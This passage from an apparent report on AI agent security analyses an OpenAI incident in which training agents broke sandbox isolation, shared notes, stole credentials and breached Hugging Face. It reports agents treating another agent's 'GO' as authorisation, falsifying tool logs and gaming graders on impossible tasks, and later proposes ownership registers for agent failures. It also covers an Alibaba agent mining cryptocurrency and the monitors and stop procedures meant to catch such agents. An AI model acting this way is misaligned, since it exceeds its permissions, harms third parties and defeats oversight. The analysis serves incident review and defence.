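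A privileged pod has nearly all the powers of the machine it runs on, and these pods could also reach the machine's disks. Kubernetes has a standard rule against this. Its Pod Security Standards define three levels, and the middle one, "baseline", forbids privileged containers and direct access to the host's files. A team turns the rule on by labelling a namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
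metadata:
  name: agent-code
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
```

The API server then rejects any privileged pod in that namespace. But an administrator can change the label to "privileged", or create a namespace without the label. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has the same weakness, because an administrator can delete it. And an agent that already controls a machine can run a program there without going through the API server.

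OpenAI's report doesn't say whether either company enforced the baseline level. Enforcing it would probably not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because they were already administrators there. It might have stopped them in the Hugging Face cluster where they created the pod, if their access there didn't let them change the rules.

Narrow permissions did stop one agent at Hugging Face. It had obtained a machine's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that machine and its pod. Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's secrets. The other agents got further because they had found an account with access to a more powerful secret. The platform team therefore has to stop an agent before it becomes an administrator, and alerts about any attempt to become one should go to a system that the cluster's administrators cannot change.

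### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a test website, but its tools could not set the time. It took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded.

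OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, an internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is good evidence that OpenAI was rewarding the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the increase. The model was also becoming more capable, which might have made its probing succeed more often. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed.

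OpenAI had trained this model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' notes but not what the model had learned. Its agents had a new message board within two days of the restart.

Tasks that no model had ever solved made the problem worse. They made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the July board. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

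The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader as well as to find answers. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but the researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

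The agents did not think they had permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." About 1,200 agents used the main board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few agents refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. No agent alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered doing so.

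Agents also accepted approval from one another. One agent stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. The agents were running without the production harness and prompt, which sharply reduced such behaviour in OpenAI's later test.

### Who knew what

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. On June 27, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other systems. They advised that the test did not have to stop.

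On July 5, after the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents controlled the package service. They took the service offline, blocked the flaw and deployed a clean copy. However, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

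By then, different people at OpenAI had seen most of the important facts. The July responders treated the incident as a break-in through a particular flaw and repaired that flaw. If they had known that agents in separate runs had been exchanging notes since May, they would have had a strong reason to ask why those agents shared a service.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the May observation didn't reach these leaders, or why the on-call staff let the June run continue. The alert may have been harder to judge because ExploitGym tests models on attacking software, so somebody could mistake a network scan for part of the task. But the responders had also found the message board, which was not part of the task.

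OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The companion post, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weak escalation among the causes. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document. An earlier response would have prevented the breach only if it had also closed the way out.

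### Where the incident could have ended

| Stage | Would a tighter platform have ended it? | Would a better-behaved model? | Would a faster decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between agents, May | Yes, with a separate package service for each run | Only if nearly every agent refrained | Possibly in late May, when staff noticed |
| Internet access, May 26 | Yes, if no service they could reach fetched outside content | Only if nearly every agent refrained | Yes, if staff had closed every route |
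| Control of the package service, June 26 | Separate services would have limited the damage | Only if nearly every agent refrained | Stopping the test on June 27 would have prevented the outage |
| Restart, July 7 | Yes, if the new service had no internet access | Perhaps, with a model that had not learned to use the board | Only if OpenAI changed the platform before restarting |
| Search for credentials, July 8–10 | Yes, by closing the internet route | It could have prevented many agents from joining | Yes, if an alert had led OpenAI to stop the test |
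| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Narrower accounts there could have limited the damage | It could have made the attack much smaller | Yes, if either company had cut off access earlier |
| OpenAI's cluster, July 19 | Yes, by removing credentials left from the earlier attack | Perhaps | Yes, within about two and a half hours of the alert |

The platform column lists the points where the incident could have been stopped most reliably. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), Horatau, a security engineer, argues that OpenAI made a familiar design mistake by connecting isolated agents to a shared component with network access. He is right about the design, because a package service with no route to the internet would have blocked the path the agents used in July, whatever they tried to do.

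It would not have closed every path, because on May 26 agents in another training workload used an approved web cache to reach Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI would also have had to check every service that fetched outside content. Horatau's title leaves out half the explanation, which is the agents' behaviour. The same design would have caused much less trouble with agents that stopped when their tasks proved impossible.

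A better model would have had to be extremely consistent to prevent the attack by itself. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents on the board had a 1% chance of attacking Hugging Face, independently of the others. About 12 would attack on average, and the chance that none did would be:

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

The rate for each agent would have to be about 0.06% for an even chance of no attack. But the agents influenced one another, so their choices were not independent. A model that joined less readily could have had a larger effect than this calculation suggests, because a dozen agents without hundreds of helpers might not have got far. However, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and one agent first ran code on the company's servers.

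The decision column shows why time matters. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets. They took control of a machine at 15:59 and created a privileged pod at 16:35. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Stopping it within an hour would have prevented all three steps. But the alert was about unusual account use, and nobody yet knew that it came from ExploitGym. To stop the test that quickly, OpenAI would have needed either a fast way to trace the activity or a willingness to pause several tests at once.

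On July 7, OpenAI would have done better to restart the model only after closing the indirect route to the internet. Waiting another week and then restarting the same model with the same package service would only have delayed the attack.

Chance also limited the damage. Many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. The attack had lost much of its strength before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

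### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has changed, or plans to change, all three areas:

| Area | Remedy | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Remove Artifactory from the research environment | The message board and the main route to the internet |
| Platform | Run risky code in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each sandbox and each cluster | One broken control opening the whole system |
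| Platform | Use its own models to test the isolation regularly | New gaps after a change |
| Model | Reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely | The search for ways to cheat on impossible tasks |
| Model | Train agents to distrust instructions from unapproved sources | Acceptance of another agent's "GO" |
| Model | Set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears in training | The unnoticed rise in probing |
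| Escalation | Monitor the written reasoning of capable models in training and tests | The lack of such monitoring during the July tests |
| Escalation | Say who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | The decisions of June 27 and July 7 |

Removing Artifactory is the most certain remedy, because agents cannot misuse a service that isn't there. Its replacement will need the same scrutiny. The training remedies address the cause of the first notes in May, but OpenAI has not published results on how well they work on the new models.

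In August, OpenAI was also still developing some of the escalation remedies: a tool to stop a given kind of test across the whole company, and a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. It had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence.

### Would the alarm have come a day earlier?

OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and they had given several earlier signs:

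| Earlier event | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet after the restart | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents post on the new message board | 2 days 13 hours |
| Agents run code in the application on Modal | 1 day 20 hours |
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours |

OpenAI doesn't say which event would have triggered the alert, and an alert about any of the first three would be consistent with its claim. An alert 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come after the agents had broken into the application on Modal.

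The agents' habits also make the claim believable. They wrote openly about cheating and acting outside their scope. Many were inclined to falsify the records of their tool calls, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained small falsifications. But the agents showed little tendency to hide their reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning would have found plenty of evidence, though it would find less if a later model wrote down fewer of its intentions.

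OpenAI's test of the monitor is less convincing. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the deployed system. If the deployed system includes it, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same case it had tuned the monitor to recognise.

OpenAI also doesn't report the monitor's false alarm rate. The July tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to attack software. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, 30,000 such runs would produce about 30 false alarms. A team could handle that number over several days, but a rate of one in 50 would produce 600. OpenAI could settle the question by running the unchanged monitor on older tests that nobody had used to improve it, then publishing when each alert occurred and how many were false.

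Someone must then respond to the alert by stopping the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27, the alert was real and the responders had found its source. The new rule would have stopped that run only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

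## Assigning each failure to a team

On the evening the database was overloaded, each of the retailer's teams could have expected the other to prevent the mistake. The ML team knew that an admission policy limited the number of copies and assumed it would catch a harmful request. The platform team assumed the model would check the database before adding copies. But six copies was within the limit, and nothing forced the model to check.

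This is an ownership gap, a failure that no team is responsible for preventing, detecting or stopping. A team may own one of these jobs while nobody owns the other two, so the retailer has to check who owns each one. The older term "responsibility gap" describes a harder problem, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine's actions because nobody had enough control over it. Andreas Matthias coined that term in 2004, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). The retailer can close many ownership gaps by assigning the job to somebody who has the means to do it.

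### Each team relies on the other

In their penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues found this mistake both in a team building on a platform and in a team building one. The developers of the GitHub assistant relied on the company's cloud platform to protect it. The second system was a platform on which customers built agents, and its designers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before production. If a customer had relied on that platform as the GitHub team relied on theirs, neither the customer nor the platform would have provided much protection.

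The problem of assigning failures to teams is older than AI agents. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations that built products around machine-learning models. Model teams often said that their job ended when they delivered a model whose accuracy had been tested. In several organisations, the product team had no plan to test the whole system either, or tested it only occasionally. Some companies gave this testing to a quality assurance team that had never tested a machine-learning product.

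Better communication helps only if it includes evidence. Anthropic and its supplier Irregular both thought their test environments were closed, so a meeting might only have reinforced that belief. The retailer's ML team should ask for a test in which the control blocks a harmful request. Requesting six copies during a database fault would have shown within minutes that the admission policy doesn't block such requests.

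### The alert goes to people who cannot explain it

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they trained an agent model called ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by misconfigured outgoing network rules or an intruder.

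But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors for mining, although it had not been asked to do either.

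The logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but they don't show why the model behaved this way. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning. In response, they built training tasks with hidden hazards and wrote examples of an agent completing those tasks safely.

Neither set of records would have been enough alone. The firewall's records showed suspicious traffic but not its cause, and the team's first warning came from the firewall, not from its measurements of training. Nahar and colleagues found a similar separation in ordinary machine-learning products. Only 11 of their 28 organisations collected any data from systems in use. Product or operations teams held that data, and the model team couldn't always see it. Some interviewees said the product and operations teams knew too little data science to report problems usefully.

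Matching timestamps worked at Alibaba because the violations recurred. If the retailer ran 200 sandboxes behind one network address, the time of a single connection wouldn't show which run made it. CNCF's paper on agent standards recommends a common clock and identifiers, such as a session or container number, that stay with each workflow. The retailer's proxy and harness could both record the run number, so that each network alert links to the agent's trace. The engineer on call also needs to know what they may stop. OpenAI's responders traced their June alert to the right test but let it continue.

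### Answerable for something it cannot change

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different agent teams at IBM. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the other team, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

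Six of the 35 interviewees said that teams had different priorities, and eight mentioned unclear accountability for what an agent does. One said it was hard to find who was responsible for a failed action because different teams had built the agent's parts. Another considered the agent "just a tool" and would blame the office worker who used it, while a third said that nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake. These are counts of people who raised each subject in interviews at one company, so they don't measure how common each problem is.

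The retailer could easily create the same situation. If it makes the ML team responsible for wrong scaling decisions, that team will need the number of open database connections, which only the platform team can supply. If the platform team has other priorities, the ML team can only rewrite the prompt, which may not help.

### Three companies behind one action

The shop agent's actions also depend on the model's developer and the cloud provider. In a Deloitte survey, 63% of technology leaders said their reliance on vendors had grown over the past year. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. The paper asks whether the blame belongs with the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to commands, or the company whose training left the model open to such requests.

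*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility in such cases should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Whoever set up the mail agent could have withheld the ability to delete the server, so under this principle they were responsible for preventing the deletion. Only the model's developer could have trained the model to refuse the request. A third party, such as the company that hosts the server, might have been the first to notice the problem. The principle is useful, but it can assign prevention, monitoring and control to different parties.

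Contracts often assign responsibility differently. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service of AI coding assistants make the software developers who use an assistant accountable for checking its output. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, but they were judging broad risks to society, not a contract for a coding tool. A company that reads only the expert opinion may not realise that its contract makes its own developers accountable for checking the assistant's output.

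### What surveys have measured

The most detailed survey of who is responsible for agents' access comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals answered separate questions about who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access, and about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*).

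| Answer | Mainly decides access | Responsible for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Included above |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity team | 9% | Not reported separately |
| Business or product owner | Not reported separately | 18% |
| Several teams together | Not reported separately | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | Not reported separately | 6% |
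| No clear owner, or unsure | 9% said no clear owner | 15% were unsure |

Baron concludes that no single team owns agents' access. This is true across the industry, but the figures could look the same if individual companies each had one clear owner and simply chose different teams. Only 9% said they had no owner.

Security or IT decides what agents can access in 47% of organisations but is responsible for their unintended actions in only 28%. If the same people answered both questions, in at least 19% of organisations security or IT decides access while responsibility for the agent's actions lies elsewhere, is shared, or is unknown to the respondent. Some of those arrangements may work well, but each needs a way for the team responsible for the agent to get its access changed.

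In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's "very clearly". Baron's summary describes the other 68% as unable to clearly distinguish them, but that group may include people who can usually tell. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Other companies that sell similar products have sponsored similar research. A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey for Token Security found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents on their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, for Oasis Security, found that 78% had no documented, formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security executives and found that fewer than half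 could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents were allowed to do.

The sponsors all benefit if identity looks like the main problem, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding about unknown agents still matters because nobody can assign an owner to an unlisted agent.

### What published frameworks leave open

The retailer could start from a published division of responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet of security controls that indicates who owns each one. It uses five roles: the model provider, the provider of a platform that connects models to business systems, the application provider, the AI customer and the cloud provider. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) describes an updated version with 247 control objectives.

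These roles apply to whole organisations. The retailer buys a model and builds its own agent, so it is both an AI customer and an application provider. The matrix can show that the retailer is responsible for protecting a tool, but the retailer has to decide which of its teams will do it.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides responsibility into layers instead. The AI platform layer includes the model and its built-in safety filters, the application layer includes data sources and plugins, and the usage layer includes what staff enter and how the company oversees them. The split between Microsoft and the customer depends on whether the customer buys finished software, a platform to build on or basic infrastructure. If the customer buys a platform, the two share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. The customer is always responsible for oversight,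 identity and access.

Shared responsibility can leave it unclear who should respond to a failure. Suppose the retailer bought its model this way, and an update made the agent restart the payment service too often. The model is in the provider's layer and oversight is in the retailer's, so each company could reasonably expect the other to act first.

The EU AI Act assigns duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model provider can't foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects the model to particular tools. It also argues that some protections, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model than in each agent built on it. This division is sensible, but a company that builds an agent for its own use may be both system provider and deployer, with no boundary between the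 two roles.

NIST, the American standards agency, takes a broader approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how an organisation should manage risk and leaves infrastructure security to other NIST documents. Bregkou found that 110 of the matrix's 247 objectives had no counterpart in either this framework or its companion on generative AI. The figure was 85 for the EU AI Act and 104 for AIUC-1, a certification for agents. By design, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of those 104 to general security standards, and the other seven include testing the response to AI incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance used its own matrix as the baseline, so these counts don't show what the matrix lacks.

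In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance that lists accountability gaps among the risks of agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition, fits the retailer's situation more closely because it separates providers of agent platforms from application developers.

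| Source | Parties it distinguishes | Example of a failure the retailer still has to assign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Five kinds of organisation | The ML team adds a tool that opens a path around the platform team's network rules |
| Microsoft's layers | Provider and customer | A model update makes the agent restart a service too often |
| EU AI Act | Model provider, system provider and deployer | The company that built the agent also runs it, and nobody in it may stop the agent |
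| NIST's risk framework | Functions within an organisation's risk management | The cluster stores a network policy but doesn't enforce it |
| AIUC-1 | The certified agent and general security standards | Nobody has rehearsed the response to an agent incident |
| CISA's joint guidance | Designers, developers, deployers and operators | An alert about the agent's traffic goes to a team without access to its traces |

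### A register for the shop agent

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends agreeing on a responsibility matrix before deployment instead of working it out after an incident. The retailer's version could be a register with one row for each failure. Six rows are enough to show how it works:

| Failure | Who prevents it | Who detects it | Who may stop the agent | Test | Review after |
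|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes another team's service | Platform team, through the agent's role | Platform engineer on call, from the audit log | Platform engineer on call | Attempt such a change with the agent's identity on a test cluster | A change to the role, or a new operator |
| Code in a sandbox contacts an outside address | Platform team, through network rules and the proxy | Platform engineer on call, from the proxy's log | Platform engineer on call | Try allowed and forbidden connections in each new sandbox | A new tool, package mirror or shared cache |
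| A customer's delivery note leads the agent to pass on data | ML team, by removing notes from logs and fixing the ticket format | ML engineer on call, from rejected tickets | Either engineer on call | Place a test order whose note contains a harmless instruction | A new model, text source or ticket field |
| The agent adds copies while the database is overloaded | ML team, using a connection count from the platform team | Platform engineer on call, if errors rise after a change | Either engineer on call | Replay past database faults | A new model, prompt or database |
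| An old agent keeps its access after the retailer replaces it | Platform team, through an expiry date | Platform team, by comparing accounts with the register each month | Platform engineer on call | Let a test agent's date pass and try its access | The end of a project, or an owner's departure |
| The agent breaks a rule that exists only in its prompt | The model's developer; the ML team can only make it rarer | ML engineer on call, from the agent's traces | Either engineer on call | Repeated trials in which breaking the rule would fix the fault | A new model version or prompt |

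The row on the overloaded database assigns prevention to the ML team and records that it needs the connection count from the platform team. If the platform team stops supplying the count, the ML team can't prevent the failure, and the two teams have to review the row. Detection belongs to the platform team because customers' errors appear in its monitoring first. Its alert should include the agent's change to checkout two minutes earlier and a link to the trace. Otherwise, the engineer on call may spend an hour looking for a hardware fault.

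Replaying a past fault tests both the agent's behaviour and the alert. The teams overload a copy of the database, start the agent and note whether it asks for more copies. They then make the harmful change themselves and time the alert, because an agent that behaved well would not have triggered it.

The old agent's access is simpler to handle, but Kubernetes role bindings have no expiry date, so somebody must write a scheduled job that deletes bindings that have passed the date in the register. The owner must renew the agent's access by that date or lose it. If the owner has left the company, nobody renews it and the access ends.

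### Stopping the agent

An engineer who has permission to stop the agent also needs to know how. In Baron's survey, which let respondents choose several methods, 49% said they would disable the agent's identity, 42% would shut down the machine or container it runs in, and 7% had no clear method. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access quickly.

Stopping the shop agent takes several steps. Deleting its role binding prevents further changes through the API server, but the harness keeps running and can still open tickets. If a Deployment manages the harness, the engineer has to set the number of copies to zero, since Kubernetes would replace a deleted pod. The log-search scripts run in separate sandboxes, which the engineer also has to delete. One command should do all this, and both teams should practise using it.

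The person who stops the agent shouldn't need to prove that it caused the failure. If it didn't, the retailer loses some automatic repairs for an hour. Restarting needs more care because the original cause may remain, as it did when OpenAI resumed its tests in July. The retailer could let either on-call engineer stop the agent alone, but require the owner of the failure to approve the restart.

Controls can also become unavailable without anyone stopping them. CNCF's paper raises the question of what an agent should do if it can't reach a central access-control system. For the shop agent, the teams could agree that it may keep reading but must not change anything until the connection returns. They should decide this in advance, since an engineer will be tempted to turn the check off during an outage.

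### A failure the retailer cannot fix

The last row of the register is for failures that the company can't fully fix on its own. Suppose the prompt forbids the agent from restarting the payment service while the finance department is closing the day's accounts. Staff close the accounts at different times and record this only in a chat channel, which the agent can read but an admission policy cannot. The agent's role has to allow restarts, and the retailer can't retrain the model, so the retailer has three choices.

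The retailer could accept the risk. Suppose 300 trials without a violation suggest a failure rate below 1%, as with the decoy service. If, five times a month, a restart would fix a fault but break the rule, the retailer should expect fewer than 0.6 violations a year, or at worst about one every 20 months. If each violation means an hour of extra work for the finance department, accepting the risk is reasonable. The head of finance should make that decision, since that department would do the extra work, and the decision should lapse when the developer releases a new model version.

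If a badly timed restart could charge customers twice, the retailer should remove the payment service from those the agent may restart. An engineer would then have to restart the payment service at night. The finance department could also record its work in a system that the admission policy's parameter program can read. That would turn the prompt's rule into an infrastructure control and reassign the failure to the platform team.

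The retailer can also report the failure to the model's developer, with transcripts from its trials, but the developer may have thousands of customers and no date for a fix. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model for the settings where harm happens. The report may eventually lead to a fix, but until then the retailer has to accept or avoid the risk, and its contract may leave it with the losses.

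### One owner or several

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues against placing all the legal duties on one party, because that party would be responsible for things beyond its knowledge and control. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* warns of the opposite problem, in which so many parties are involved that nobody is accountable. Both problems also exist between teams in one company.

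Joint ownership can be safer if both teams do the work. Suppose one team alone would catch 90% of risky changes to the agent. If a second team checks them independently and just as carefully, only 1% get past both. But each team may check less carefully because the other is checking too. If each catches only 60%, together they catch:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

This is worse than the single team. Two equally careful teams must each catch more than about 68% to do better than one team that catches 90%. Their checks also have to be independent, which is unlikely if both read the same summary of the change.

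The retailer should therefore name one owner for each failure, though several people can contribute. The owner makes sure that every cell in the row has a name in it, that the tests happen and that the other team delivers what it promised. The owner doesn't need to understand every control, but does need one power that the other team cannot block, such as restricting the agent to read-only access until somebody fixes the problem. Without that power, the owner would be in the same position as the IBM developer whose agent depended on another team's faulty tool.

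### A central security team or controls in the platform

Eykholt and colleagues argue that developers and users can't all become experts in agent security, and call for ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes, that a developer can add with a simple call. Sharing protections could save a lot of engineering time. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes four to ten days of engineering. At five days each, 30 teams would spend 150 days building nearly the same thing, and would probably make different mistakes. If the platform team builds these protections once, each new agent starts with a separate identity and a closed network.

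A fault in a shared control also affects every agent that uses it, so the platform team has to test the control more thoroughly than any one of the 30 teams would. The control protects only the agents on that platform. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 5% of organisations used a single platform for agents, while 43% used four or more. A central security team can look for agents on every platform, compare incidents and keep the register. However, if it has to approve every new tool, teams may wait weeks or start running agents without asking.

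The platform team's job is changing as well. In Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), Arnaud Lheureux and David Wright expect platform teams to supply agents that already contain the company's standards. Some standards would be written as instructions to the agent, backed by automatic checks on the code it produces and finally by cloud policy. The layered checks are sound, but a rule in an agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, even if the platform team wrote the rule. A platform team that supplies such agents therefore needs to test them on realistic tasks after each model update, as an ML team would.

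If the retailer has two or three agents on one cluster, it can build the controls into its platform and have one engineer maintain the register. If it later has 30 agents on four platforms, it will probably need a small central team to find unlisted agents and run tests across all four platforms. The platform teams should still own the controls, because they are the ones who can repair them at night.
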